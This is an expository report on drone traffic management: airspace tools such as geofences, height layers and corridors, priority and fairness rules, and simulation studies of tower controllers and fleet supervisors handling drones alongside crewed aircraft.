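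### The helicopter and the missing tube

The software can limit Sam even when she has time and authority. In the study's ambulance helicopter case, she puts a temporary geofence around the hospital's landing site. Because drone traffic is heavy, she routes drones around it clockwise in the lower layer and anticlockwise in the upper layer.

If the helicopter had to land beside a road accident instead, that geofence would protect the wrong place. The controllers in the second workshop discussed a geofence that moves with the helicopter, a temporary stationary one, and a tube, a corridor of air reserved for the flight. The right choice would depend on how well the drones could comply, since a moving geofence is little use if it travels faster than the drones can get out of its way.

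The researchers based their design on free flight, in which drones may choose their own routes outside closed areas. Sam can close an area, but she can't reserve a tube for the helicopter, even if she sees that a tube would be the best answer. In a city where drones already flew through a network of tubes, giving one to the helicopter would be routine. Under free flight, she might try to approximate one with geofences, but she would have to do it while the helicopter was on its way.

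The designers made the decision that matters here long before the emergency, when they chose free flight over a tube network. Free flight gives drone companies more choice of route, and a tube network would have its own blind spots. But removing Sam's low-level work does not give her the missing tube.

The study also argues that such systems limit what people can imagine as well as what they can do. The workshop is weak evidence for this, because the controllers thought of tubes even though the simulator they saw was built for free flight. But the researchers had invited them to ask "what if", and they had no real helicopter to deal with. A traffic manager who had used only geofences for ten years might not think of a tube in the two minutes available.

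The display could have a similar effect. The simulator marks conflicts between drones with crosses, which encourages the operator to fix conflicts, but it does not show noise or crowds on the ground. A simpler map would probably help Sam fix conflicts faster, but a layer showing crowds could help her notice that the drones were flying over a street festival.

One of the study's unused scenarios describes a partial remedy, a "super user" who builds reusable parts for the airspace and tries out new ways to organise it. After hearing the controllers' question, a super user could add a tube to the system and test it in the simulator before the next helicopter needed one.

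## Setting the rules for the traffic: routes, closures and priorities

A traffic manager who cannot steer individual drones can still change where hundreds of them fly by changing the airspace rules. She can close an area, assign heights, lay out routes, or limit speeds and the number of drones. The drone companies' software then has to plan flights that comply. Each of these measures usually shifts some noise, delay or battery use to someone else.

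### Geofences

The manager chooses a geofence's boundary, its hours and who may enter. In the scenario in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, Sam prepares for an evening football match. She considers giving the television company's drones the lower layer of airspace over the stadium and all other drones the upper layer. Instead, she sets up a geofence that only the television drones may enter. The other drones have to fly around it, but they no longer pass over the crowd.

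A new geofence can conflict with flight plans that the software has already approved. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires service suppliers to keep checking approved flights against new restrictions, and to change or withdraw approvals where necessary. A drone already in the air can wait only as long as its battery lasts. Earlier in Sam's day, a delivery truck sends out 15 drones in one neighbourhood, and the system automatically closes the area to other drones. One drone waits outside, then lands at a spot the system assigns so that it doesn't run out of power.

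The detour can be short. If a three-mile route runs through the middle of a circular geofence one mile across, flying around the edge adds 0.17 miles, or about ten seconds at 60 miles per hour. The noise changes more, because drones that used to spread over a mile-wide strip now follow the edges.

A one-way rule can delay a drone more than the geofence itself does. Suppose traffic has to go clockwise around the circle, and an eastbound drone's direct route passes a tenth of a mile inside the southern edge. Going around the south side would add less than a second, but clockwise traffic heading east has to pass on the north side, which adds half a mile and about 32 seconds. This is a good reason for the second, anticlockwise layer that Sam adds above the first at the hospital, since the drone can climb to it and take the short way round.

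### Height layers

Sam can move a whole delivery service to another height with one setting. The service keeps its direct routes, and its software only has to recalculate the climb and descent. The controllers in the second Linköping workshop thought that separate layers for different directions would be easy to introduce. Other ideas from the discussion were to put passenger drones above small ones and to have drones from several lanes take turns merging.

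Flying in a higher layer takes more time and battery power, but it is quieter for the people directly below. Sound from a small source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, as when a service moves from 150 to 300 feet.

A 400-foot ceiling leaves little room for layers. Layers also cannot separate traffic completely, because drones in the upper layer have to pass through the lower one when they take off and when they descend to deliver. The air around a busy depot therefore needs some other protection.

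### Route networks

In another scenario, the Linköping researchers sent drones through a grid of tubes, like a road network. The manager decides which tubes exist and when they are open, and the companies' software finds a path through them. Fixed routes make traffic easier to predict but expose the same houses to noise every day.

Someone also has to decide how much room to set aside on each route before the day's orders come in. *Stochastic Corridor Time Network Capacity Planning for Low Altitude Airspace Systems* (2026) models this decision with six artificial patterns of city delivery demand. A planner pays to reserve corridor space at particular times, then earns money from the deliveries that fit. When the researchers raised the price of space, the planner's total spending rose at first because the planner cut reservations only slightly. Spending fell only once the price had made many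 deliveries unattractive. If real companies behaved this way, a modest corridor charge would raise money for a city without removing much traffic.

### Limits on speed and numbers

The manager can also cap how many drones are in the air at once. If the cap is 100 and each flight takes six minutes, companies can launch up to 1,000 flights an hour. If 1,200 orders arrive evenly over an hour, the last one waits 12 minutes for take-off.

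If a geofence or a speed limit makes each flight 10% longer, the same cap allows only 909 launches an hour, and the last order waits 19 minutes. A manager who sets each limit separately could easily miss that a 10% increase in flight time increases the longest wait by 60%.

The European Commission's regulation requires member states to consider the available capacity for drone traffic when they set airspace constraints, but it gives no number. *Who Can Safely Wait?* (2026) considers a limit that may come from the mobile network drones use to communicate, rather than from the risk of collision. When expected traffic gets close to what the network can support, the traffic management system could delay departures, change speeds, reroute some flights or hold back additional ones. The network calculation shows when there are too many drones, but not which of these responses to use.

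Capacity also depends on how much airspace each flight reserves. *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (2026) points out that fixed reservation rules often produce oversized volumes. Smaller volumes could let more drones fly under the same safety rules, if the drones can stay inside them.

### Two delivery hubs

The Linköping researchers used their simulator to show how a manager might combine these tools. In Sam's original scenario, people come home from work and want their parcels, and drones from two neighbouring hubs keep crossing paths. Each drone avoids the others by itself, but the constant avoidance makes traffic inefficient.

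The researchers noticed that Sam acted only after the problem had happened, so they replayed the task as planning. In this version, both services had approval for the risk to people on the ground, but neither had started flying. One of the researchers' recordings shows the following steps.

| Time (min:sec) | What the person at the controls did or saw |
|---|---|
| 0:13 | Opened the two planned services for inspection |
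| 0:47 | Noticed that both used the same altitudes |
| 1:06 | Fast-forwarded to see the traffic at full volume |
| 1:08 | Saw the predicted conflicts |
| 1:47 | Put a geofence around each hub that admitted only that hub's drones |
| 2:15 | Saw that the services still conflicted between the hubs |
| 2:40 | Moved service A to a different height |
| 2:54 | Saw those conflicts disappear |
| 3:06 | Fast-forwarded again to look for new conflicts |
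| 3:23 | Judged that the two services no longer conflicted |

The geofences protected each hub from the other company's traffic, but they could not separate drones of the same company, which also came into conflict as they took off and landed.

Three minutes and 23 seconds is fast, but the researchers had already played the scenario several times and had only one pair of services to compare. Ten services would make 45 pairs. At the same pace, comparing them would take more than two and a half hours, although one geofence might solve the problem for several pairs at once.

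### Judging, acting, inspecting, reconsidering

According to *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, the person worked out the solution by repeating a cycle four times, rather than planning all of it before acting. In each cycle, the person judged the traffic against a goal, changed something, inspected the result, and then reconsidered what the problem was. On the six-level scale, the changes were mostly generic plans and their implementation, while the judgements between them concerned frames, effects and values.

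At first, the person expected conflicts wherever the routes crossed. The simulation showed conflicts at the hubs, so the person next tried to keep other traffic away from them. Once the geofences had done that, it was easier to see that the remaining conflicts were a problem of height. The researchers compare this process to a conversation, an idea from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work. He called the situation's response to each move "backtalk".

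The simulator showed conflicts but not noise, so the work ended once the services no longer conflicted, even if service A's new height had increased noise on the ground.

### Before take-off or after

The same cycle would be much harder to use in live traffic. The manager first saw the conflicts at 1:08 and finished separating the routes at 3:23, 2 minutes and 15 seconds later. A drone flying at 60 miles per hour covers two and a quarter miles in that time, most of a three-mile delivery. Many drones would have passed the crossing before the manager finished.

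The services would also have to renegotiate their plans after every attempt. Sam can delete a misplaced geofence and try again before the service starts, but if she misplaces one during the evening rush, drones change course and may have to change back. Jessen's simulation, in which 40 flights needed new plans at once, suggests that the network could still be working on her first attempt when she makes the second.

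The Linköping researchers argue that waiting until the last moment leaves people with fewer possible actions and less time to question what kind of problem they face. Before the start, Sam could change either service's height or refuse final approval until the companies found a better plan. Once drones are in the air, she can only ask for changes the drones can make in time.

Planning early restricts the companies, which must then follow the authorised plan. It also cannot account for unforeseen events such as fires, so European law allows suppliers to change an authorisation during any phase of a flight.

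### Noise against minutes

Suppose 200 drones fly over a quiet street each evening, and a detour would add 30 seconds to each flight. Software can calculate that the detour would add 100 minutes of flying each evening, but someone must decide how to weigh flying time against keeping the street quiet before the software can determine whether the detour is worthwhile.

The Linköping study leaves open whether the traffic manager, the drone company or the computer should make this decision. The company has an obvious interest in short routes. In the study's example, urban planners set a goal of less noise, and fast delivery may have to give way to it. That seems better than leaving the decision to the company, because the planners answer to residents as well as customers.

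In Europe, member states may designate U-space airspace for environmental or privacy reasons as well as for safety. National authorities must coordinate the restrictions in that airspace with other bodies, including local ones. Cities must therefore be included in the discussion, but the regulation does not give them a veto.

Conventional air traffic has a similar arrangement. According to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, airlines, airports, air forces and others take part in decisions about capacity, but a single supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision.

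Everyone also has to measure the result the same way. A company might report average noise over the day, while the city counts loud flights after 9 p.m. Moving deliveries from the afternoon to the late evening could leave the company's figure unchanged and make the city's much worse.

### Who goes first

The missing priority rule that the controllers noticed matters more for software, which needs a rule in advance, than for people, who can improvise when two urgent flights need the same airspace. Even a program that looks for the best schedule needs someone to define "best". *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (2026) notes that such a program can use one measure or several, ranked in order of importance. If the only measure is total delay, the program may keep delaying the same small company's flights because that keeps the total lowest.

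European law that began to apply in January 2023 requires suppliers to give priority to special operations, including police and medical flights, and to handle requests of equal priority in the order they were filed. If a police drone and a drone carrying blood both count as special operations, the one whose operator filed first goes first. Software can apply this rule instantly, but the filing order doesn't reflect how urgently a patient needs the blood.

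The first operator to file may not be the first to get approval. In one sequence that Jessen describes, a rival files later but gets approval first because its supplier finishes the conflict check sooner. The first operator's supplier then has to repeat its check with up-to-date information, even though the two flights do not conflict.

### Three flights and one block of air

Imagine that three drones each need the same block of air for one minute, and that only one of them can have it.

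| Flight | Filed | Take-off | Priority class | Reaches the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof inspection | 09:00 | 12:02 | Low | 12:04:40 |
| Urgent parcel | 11:20 | 12:01 | High | 12:04:20 |
| Meal | 11:30 | 12:03 | High | 12:04:00 |

Under first come, first served, the roof inspection wins because its operator filed more than two hours before the others. If the software compares priority classes and then take-off times, the urgent parcel wins. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) proposes a third rule, ordering aircraft by how soon each can reach the contested point. With all three in the air, the meal would go first.

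All three rules keep the drones apart, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than safety. First come, first served gives the block to the inspection, which needs it least. The inspection could probably move to the afternoon without much trouble, but the meal would get cold if it had to wait.

### Sharing out priority

*A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025), a study from the Technical University of Madrid, measured how much early filing helps. The researchers ran 100 simulations, each with 16 operators and 1,600 flights over 24 hours, in an area slightly larger than the one Amazon serves from a single site. Some operators filed three to six hours before take-off, and others half an hour to four hours before.

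Under first come, first served, operators who filed early typically had an approval rate 1.66 times that of operators who filed late. This favours businesses that know their schedule in advance, such as agricultural surveyors, over those that wait for orders. Earlier research reviewed in *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) also found that some companies can face longer delays than others depending on when they file.

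The Madrid researchers propose deciding between conflicting requests 20 minutes before take-off, using the class-then-take-off rule from the example. This removed almost all of the early filers' advantage and hardly changed the overall share of approved flights. The disadvantage is that a surveyor, for example, could travel to a site and learn only 20 minutes before the flight that the drone cannot take off. To reduce this uncertainty, the researchers suggest giving operators an estimate of their chances when they file.

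Companies choose the priority class themselves, so they could all choose "high". To prevent this, each request uses up tokens, and a flight that occupies more airspace for longer uses more. Authorities decide how to hand out the tokens, and this choice strongly affects the results in the simulations.

| How authorities hand out tokens | Who gains an advantage |
|---|---|
| Without limit | Companies that exaggerate how urgent their flights are |
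| The same number to each company | Small companies |
| For money | Companies that earn more per flight |
| In proportion to past flights | None of the groups that the researchers compared |

The last method looks fair when judged by equal approval rates, but it would give established companies more tokens at the start than a new company, which has no past flights. None of the compared groups consisted of newcomers. The simulation also rejected every conflicting flight outright, although in practice many could take another route or leave a few minutes later. The researchers did not ask regulators or drone companies what they thought of the idea.

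Tokens can also reduce crowding. In another test, crossing the busiest areas required up to five times as many tokens, and the companies' software routed flights around them. The crowded spots disappeared, but flights got longer and the software approved slightly fewer of them. Spreading drones out also brings noise to neighbourhoods that had little before, so a city might prefer to keep some crowding above a motorway.

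Authorities could instead let the parties bargain. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, tested this for conventional air traffic, where managers of different sectors disagreed about how to reroute flights. The managers traded credits to reach an agreement, while a regulator used something like a tax to steer them towards efficient and fair results. The strength of the tax affected both how efficient the agreement was and how quickly they reached it. A person using such a system would set the tax instead of deciding each dispute. Bargaining would suit planning better than emergencies, when there may be no time for several rounds of offers.

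### What should count against a flight

Authorities also have to decide on what grounds to refuse a flight that conflicts with no other. *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that suffered interference, climbed unexpectedly and nearly crashed. Its operators grounded it for repairs, but a few days later another pilot flew it unrepaired and it crashed. The American authorisation system at the time did not consider a drone's history or a pilot's competence, so it had no basis for refusing the second flight.

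Gohar and colleagues asked drone pilots, emergency responders and members of the public to approve or reject nine fictional flight requests. One was to film a school football match in high winds, with an inexperienced pilot and a drone that had crashed before. Respondents thought the type of flight and the conditions mattered most, but they also wanted the system to consider the pilot and the drone. Several objected to any use of AI in these decisions, and better rules alone would probably not change their minds.

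## Tower controllers stepping in where drones meet crewed aircraft

Near an airport, drone traffic has to fit around crewed aircraft. A tower controller directs the crewed aircraft by radio, while software directs the drones in the airspace next to them. When a helicopter or light aircraft needs airspace that drones are using, European rules make air traffic control responsible for moving the boundary between the two areas.

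*Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Janisch, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports three simulation experiments on whether tower controllers can step in where drones meet crewed aircraft. In the last experiment, drones came too close to crewed aircraft 17 times, although the controllers had usually noticed the problem minutes earlier.

### Where the routes cross

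Two of the experiments simulate Rotterdam The Hague Airport, which handles almost 200 flights a day in June and about 100 in December. The airport lies between the two cities, and its control zone, the airspace its tower is responsible for, covers much of the urban area. A drone flying straight from a hospital in The Hague to one in Rotterdam would cross the path of landing airliners. Drones inspecting railways and motorways would share routes with light aircraft and could meet them head-on, according to Janisch, van Aken and Borst (2022), in *Ecological Collaborative Interface for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management and Tower Control*.

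Height keeps most of this traffic apart. The drones stay below 120 metres (about 400 feet), and airliners fly that low only close to the runway. Light aircraft stay low for longer as they arrive and depart. Ambulance helicopters, which make up about a tenth of Rotterdam's flights, are the hardest to plan for because they can take off in any direction, fly low, and land beside hospitals and roads where drones are flying.

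Tower controllers normally follow nearby aircraft by looking out of the window, but they cannot see small drones several miles away. They need a screen that shows where the drones are and how each one could respond to an airspace closure. A medical drone can fly around the closed area, but a drone inspecting a railway has to stay beside the track, so it must wait or land.

The European system relies on segregation, so drones and crewed aircraft never use the same block of air at the same time. Controllers are more used to separation, in which aircraft share the air and someone keeps them a minimum distance apart. Regulators have not yet set a minimum distance between crewed aircraft and small drones flying beyond visual line of sight, so the Delft researchers had to choose their own.

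### Closing an area, step by step

Dynamic airspace reconfiguration means opening and closing parts of the airspace to drones during operations, so that crewed aircraft can use them. Janisch explains it with the example of a light aircraft arriving at Rotterdam:

1. The UTM system sends the drones' positions and planned routes to the controller's screen.
2. The controller notices that two drones will conflict with the light aircraft.
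3. The controller selects the aircraft's arrival route and the circuit it will fly around the runway, and closes both to drones.
4. The UTM system turns the closure into a geofence and notifies the two drones, which change course.
5. The new routes appear on the controller's screen.
6. Once the aircraft has landed, the controller reopens the area and the drones can return to their original routes.

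The light aircraft has priority even if one of the drones is carrying medical supplies.

Drones need time to leave a closed area. European guidance proposes an anticipation time of two minutes and advance notice of ten minutes. At 24 knots, roughly the average drone speed in the last experiment, a drone covers about 1.5 kilometres in two minutes. Ten minutes' notice is reasonable for a scheduled airliner, but an ambulance helicopter may have to leave sooner.

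The regulation does not specify which controller should close the airspace. Janisch gave the job to the tower controller, who already directs crewed aircraft at the heights where they are most likely to meet drones.

### Rotterdam with geofences alone

Nine licensed controllers from two countries, five of whom worked in towers, took part in the first experiment from home during the pandemic. Their screen divided the airspace around Rotterdam into a grid. They could close or reopen each square with a click, and software then rerouted the drones. The controllers could not give instructions to any aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. They had to keep drones at least 600 metres horizontally from crewed aircraft while delaying the drones as little as possible.

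Each controller completed eight five-minute runs. The four traffic scenarios focused on airliners, light aircraft, an ambulance helicopter, and a combination of all three with twice as much traffic. Controllers did each scenario once with squares one nautical mile wide and once with squares one kilometre wide. The researchers recorded the controllers' clicks, the distances between aircraft and the drones' delays, and asked the controllers to explain their strategies.

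The controllers usually closed squares until the crewed aircraft were safe, then reopened some to shorten the drones' routes. Most also used these geofences to steer individual drones, which the researchers had not intended. Controllers often steer a slower aircraft behind a faster one, but here they could not tell a drone to turn, so they closed a square in front of it to make the software turn it. Some closed every way out, which left the drone circling until they reopened one.

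Making a drone circle could save it time. The software treated every closure as indefinite, so it could send a drone on a long detour around a square that the controller might plan to reopen within a minute. But each closure applied to all drones, so a square closed for one drone could divert another, sometimes into a new conflict with a crewed aircraft.

Drones came within 600 metres of crewed aircraft nine times in the 72 runs. More than half of these losses of separation involved ambulance helicopters, and most occurred under controllers who used a less cautious strategy. The count is weak evidence of how often this would happen at a real airport, because the researchers arranged the traffic so that every aircraft would have a conflict if nobody acted.

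Smaller squares brought drones closer to crewed aircraft on average but did not consistently shorten the drones' flights. Most controllers did not notice that the squares had changed size. When asked, the controllers said they preferred the larger squares because those needed fewer clicks.

The screen also showed how far each drone could divert before running low on power. Controllers who concentrated on safety hardly used it, while those who tried to save the drones time found it helpful for predicting the drones' routes. Most controllers would have let a high-priority drone go before a light aircraft if they could have directed both, which is the opposite of the European rule.

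In the experiment, geofences alone did not give controllers enough say over where drones went. The controllers asked for a way to tell a drone to wait.

### Commands for single drones at Valencia

The next experiment added such commands. It was part of AURA, an EU-funded project on how air traffic control and U-space should work together. AURA's concept includes a dynamic airspace reconfiguration manager, who moves the boundary between crewed aircraft and drones as traffic changes. Airspace near the runway can stay closed to most drones, while other areas open to them when there is little crewed traffic. At airports, the tower controller would also do this job. AURA assumed that automation and a good display would keep the extra work manageable.

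A five-day experiment tested this in a simulation of Valencia's airport, which lies between the city and a large industrial area. Two recently licensed but inactive tower controllers took turns in the tower position. Each of the four 75-minute scenarios had 184 to 186 drones and 20 to 34 crewed aircraft.

This time the controllers also directed the crewed aircraft by radio. Between instructions, they had to sort and fill in flight strips, the labels controllers use to track flights. This made them look away from the screen, as they would in a real tower to check the runway.

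Geofences followed the usual routes of crewed aircraft instead of a square grid. Two corridors near the runway could open for high-priority drones, and the controller could order any single drone to change route, orbit or land. A fleet supervisor monitored the high-priority drones but could not speak to the controller, because the UTM system was expected to coordinate between them.

The controllers left most of the geofences unused because crewed aircraft were already flying above the drones over much of the control zone. They mainly closed the corridors, the final approach and the areas around hospital helipads. They never ordered a drone to land, even in an emergency.

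The experiment had only two controllers, too few for a meaningful statistical analysis. But it was the only one of the three in which the same person directed crewed aircraft and managed drones, so it is the most relevant to AURA's idea of combining the two jobs.

### Active and passive control

Janisch identified two strategies at Valencia. In active control, the controller directs drones individually, much like crewed aircraft. In passive control, which the controllers called "activate and forget", the controller closes a larger area in advance and lets the software route the drones around it.

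Tower controllers often used active control when there was little crewed traffic. If a corridor was going to be closed only briefly, they told an approaching drone to orbit so that the software would not send it on a longer route. They also stepped in when the software failed to move a drone out of a closed area before a helicopter landed. The software took a few seconds to work out a new route, and the controllers were often quicker.

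Controllers used passive control more often in later runs and when crewed traffic was heavy. One controller preferred to close a corridor well before an aircraft arrived, explaining that it was easy to forget about the drones at busy times.

Suppose six drones are heading for a corridor as an airliner approaches. The controller can close the corridor with one action and reopen it with another. Telling the drones to wait individually takes six commands, releasing them takes six more, and the controller has to remember which ones are waiting. But closing the corridor delays all six, even if four would have crossed safely before the airliner arrived.

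Passive control also depends on timing. If the controller forgets to close an area early enough, drones may still be inside when the aircraft arrives, and the controller can then only direct them one by one. The controllers therefore still had to watch the drones' routes and could not entirely "forget" them.

Both controllers said they would prefer to use passive control normally and active control for conflicts at short notice. They also suggested opening more airspace near the airport to drones during quiet hours, then closing it before scheduled traffic picked up. This would leave fewer decisions for busy periods. They wanted fewer tools because they felt tempted to overrule the software when the commands were on the screen.

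Other controllers may not share this preference. Janisch cites a study by Zou and Borst in which most of the 24 participants (12 controllers and 12 drone experts) preferred to direct the drones actively.

### Seventeen losses of separation

In *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation*, Janisch, Wen and colleagues ran another Rotterdam experiment in 2024 with ten licensed controllers from four countries, eight of them current or former tower controllers. Working from home, each controller completed three 15-minute scenarios with five crewed aircraft and 20 to 22 drones, some of which had technical failures or met strong winds. As in the first experiment, the controllers could not direct crewed aircraft, so they could give the drones their full attention.

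The tools were much better than before. Controllers could close several squares in one movement, or close the whole path ahead of a crewed aircraft with a single click. They could tell a drone to loiter, go to an emergency landing site or land immediately, but could not give it a new route as at Valencia. A conflict detection tool marked in red the squares where a drone and a crewed aircraft were likely to meet.

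The researchers set minimum distances of 1,000 metres horizontally and 500 feet vertically. Five controllers had to consider only the horizontal distance, and the other five had to consider both. The researchers expected the first group to do better, since drones and crewed aircraft are at similar heights near the runway, but it had nine losses of separation and the second group had eight. The averages for safety, drone delays and use of the interface did not differ significantly either, although with only five people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

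In 29 of the 30 runs, there were fewer conflicts than there would have been without action. Nine of the 17 remaining losses of separation involved light aircraft, five involved ambulance helicopters and three involved airliners. Most happened near the end of the runway. In the worst case, a drone came within about 46 metres of a helicopter horizontally and 19 feet vertically.

Janisch considers the losses of separation severe because all of them broke both the horizontal and the vertical limit. But in 12 of the 17 cases, the drone stayed more than 800 metres away horizontally, and only four would have counted as losses under the first experiment's 600-metre limit. The controllers might have left less room under that limit, though. The simulated UTM system also did not automatically keep drones away from crewed aircraft, whereas a real drone should have a detect-and-avoid system as a last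 resort.

Four controllers had losses of separation with the same distances, 852.17 metres and 46.53 feet, between a light aircraft and a surveillance drone in the same scenario. Probably none of them intervened in the encounter. The 17 losses therefore involve fewer than 17 kinds of mistake, and a single change to the display or the route might have prevented several of them.

### Why two minutes' warning was not enough

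On average, controllers had started investigating the conflict more than two minutes before the losses. The researchers reviewed the recordings to find out what went wrong.

| Main cause | Losses of separation |
|---|---|
| The controller misjudged the distance | 7 |
| The controller relied on the conflict detection tool | 4 |
| The controller was busy with another conflict | 2 |
| The controller was unsure when an aircraft would take off | 1 |
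| The researchers could not tell | 3 |

A circle around each crewed aircraft showed the minimum horizontal distance, but the controllers seem to have paid more attention to whether the routes crossed. Routes that don't cross can still bring a drone within 1,000 metres of an aircraft.

The conflict detection tool had a similar weakness. It looked for squares that a drone and a crewed aircraft would occupy at the same time. Aircraft in neighbouring squares can also be too close, so making the red square disappear did not necessarily solve the problem. The tool also ignored height, so controllers had to compare the two aircraft's altitudes themselves.

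In one case, the tool marked the right drone, but the controller was watching a different one. By the time the controller noticed, only a few seconds were left.

Controllers also had trouble steering the drones. Seven of the ten used active control, but they could not give a drone a route, so they closed one or two squares to force it to turn. The software sometimes turned the drone in an unexpected direction or diverted others too, and the controller then had to work out where they were all going before trying again.

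On average, controllers changed the geofences 37 times in 15 minutes, or about once every 24 seconds. At that rate, they could make five changes in two minutes. Janisch and colleagues compare this with a concept for airliners flying between airports, which requires at least 20 minutes between airspace changes. Two minutes may be plenty of time to close one large area, but not to guide a drone by trial and error.

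A heavy workload is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had kept traffic at an average level, and the controllers reported that they understood the situation well and thought they had kept the traffic safe. A controller who believes a conflict is over has no reason to keep working on it, so better warnings might have helped more than extra time.

### Was passive control safer?

The 2024 paper reports that the three controllers who used passive control had no losses of separation, but the thesis lists one passive controller with one loss. Passive control looks safer in either version, but three people are too few to be sure. They also chose the strategy themselves, so they may simply have been more cautious.

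Passive control took less work. Of the five controllers who only had to consider horizontal distance, the one who used passive control interacted with the screen an average of 74 times per scenario, while the four who used active control averaged between 302 and 390. However, the controller with the highest average had no losses, so active control can work, at least for a controller with no other tasks.

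The experiment may have encouraged active control, because the researchers had asked the controllers to disrupt the drones as little as possible, which is hard to do by closing large areas. One controller who used active control would have preferred the passive strategy but wanted to save the drones time. If they had been told to accept longer drone delays, more controllers might have closed larger areas, even with the same tools.

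### Fixed boundaries and predictable drones

One of Janisch's proposals is to keep drones permanently away from the standard routes of crewed aircraft. This could have prevented many of the losses in the last experiment, since 12 of the 17 involved airliners or light aircraft, which mostly follow such routes. It would not have helped as much with the five that involved helicopters, because their routes change with every emergency and can't be enclosed by a fixed boundary.

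Fixed boundaries also force drones to take detours when no crewed aircraft are nearby. The drone flying between the two hospitals would have to go around the runway approach even when no airliner was due for an hour. Opening and closing the area on a schedule, as the Valencia controllers suggested, would avoid some of these detours.

Janisch also wants drones to behave more predictably. Flight rules could specify how drones give way to crewed aircraft, so that a controller would know in advance which way a drone will turn. Geofences could have an end time, which would let the software compare a short wait with a long detour. A geofence could also apply to a single drone, so that closing a square to that drone would not divert the others. Janisch and colleagues add that controllers might intervene less if the display explained the software's decisions.

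These changes would make active control easier, but would not solve the most common problem in the last experiment, which was misjudging the distance. To avoid this, controllers would need a warning that covers both horizontal distance and height. Six of the ten controllers preferred vertical limits and thought horizontal ones were necessary only when crewed aircraft were flying low, but the conflict detection tool did not help them with vertical limits.

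The researchers also suggest letting the UTM system close areas automatically when it detects a conflict. The software would need the position of every crewed aircraft, including light aircraft and helicopters. It could react faster than a person, but if an aircraft's position were missing, an area could stay open when it should be closed.

### A separate airspace manager

Nine of the ten controllers agreed that the job needed another person. Janisch also proposes separating the roles of tower controller and airspace manager. Opening and closing airspace is closer to planning than to directing aircraft, and tower controllers do not usually train for it. According to Janisch and colleagues, experiments by Teutsch and others confirmed that a separate manager greatly reduces the tower controller's workload when traffic is heavy.

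The last Rotterdam experiment, however, partly tested the use of a separate manager, because its participants dealt only with drones. There were still 17 losses of separation. Hiring another person would not be enough if that person used the same tools in the same way. The manager would also need better warnings and training in when to close a large area early.

A tower controller and a separate airspace manager would also have to coordinate. Suppose an ambulance helicopter's pilot asks the tower for an immediate departure. The tower controller has to pass the route to the manager, who closes the area, checks that the drones have left and reports back before the helicopter can safely take off. A tower controller who also managed the airspace could skip both conversations.

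If a drone doesn't leave in time, the manager and the tower controller might both give it instructions, or each might assume that the other is dealing with it. Janisch and colleagues therefore call for clear procedures on who intervenes. The manager could reasonably handle planned closures, while the tower controller keeps a simple way to close an area in an emergency. The three Delft experiments did not test this arrangement.

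### The controllers' federation on workload

IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, opposes any increase in total workload without proof that people and automation can handle it safely together, in abnormal events as well as normal traffic. The policy is provisional until the federation's member associations approve it.

The federation also wants to avoid new situations where controllers must use different procedures for different kinds of aircraft in the same area. If that is unavoidable, someone should first check that the workload stays acceptable. The federation recommends introducing drones in phases, first in their own airspace and later in airspace shared with crewed aircraft, and wants working controllers to help design the system.

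In CANSO's *Managing risk in controlled airspace*, Andres Van Swalm, head of the drone traffic management company Unifly, argues that routine drone work would make controllers' jobs less safe. He thinks controllers should step in only for exceptions, such as a drone that endangers a crewed aircraft. They could then create a temporary no-fly zone with one action, and all drones inside would automatically land or leave.

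The Delft results suggest this would be harder than it sounds. Controllers in the last experiment could close an aircraft's whole path with one click, but most still tried to steer individual drones. At Valencia, the simulated software sometimes left a drone inside a closed area, and the controller had to move it. Closing an area is enough only if the drones reliably leave and the controller trusts them to.

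By IFATCA's standard, there is not yet enough evidence to give tower controllers the extra job of managing drones. The two Rotterdam experiments left out the controllers' normal work, and the Valencia experiment had only two controllers. None of the three simulated the view from the tower, which normally takes up much of a controller's attention. A convincing test would need more controllers, and they would have to direct crewed aircraft by radio and watch the runway while managing the drones.

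## How many drones one person can supervise

The number of drones that each fleet supervisor may handle largely determines how many people a delivery company needs. Zipline and Uber could have roughly 8,000 drones in the air by 2029. Supervising them would require 2,000 people on duty if each handled four drones, but only 80 if each handled 100.

Regulators have approved both ratios, under very different conditions. In the experiment closest to real deliveries, pilots at Wing were no busier with 76 drones than with about 30. But the experiment left out many of the problems that become more frequent as a fleet grows.

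### The fan-out estimate

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can reasonably supervise at a required level of performance. The classic estimate depends on how long a robot can run unattended and how long each interaction with it takes:

fan-out = (time unattended ÷ interaction time) + 1

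If a robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of a person's time, one person can supervise five robots, a fan-out of five. The person helps the four other robots while the first one works, then returns just as it needs help again.

The estimate fits delivery drones poorly because they rarely need help. Suppose each flight lasts six minutes and one flight in 200 needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's time. A drone then averages 20 hours of flight time between requests, and the formula gives a fan-out of about 2,400. To manage that many, the supervisor would have to work without a break, and each request would have to arrive just as the previous one ended.

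With 240 drones, the same supervisor would be busy only a tenth of the time. But if requests came at random, about one in ten would arrive while the supervisor was still dealing with another. Some events also affect every drone at once. If all 240 drones each needed 30 seconds of the supervisor's attention because of a thunderstorm, the last one would wait almost two hours, and its battery would run out long before then.

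A single command to the whole fleet can solve this problem. Wing's supervisors, for example, can pause all new departures at once, which takes no longer with 240 drones than with 24. The formula also leaves out work that isn't tied to a particular drone, such as checking the weather or watching for helicopters. Hunt and colleagues note that fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that setting one limit for everyone is impractical.

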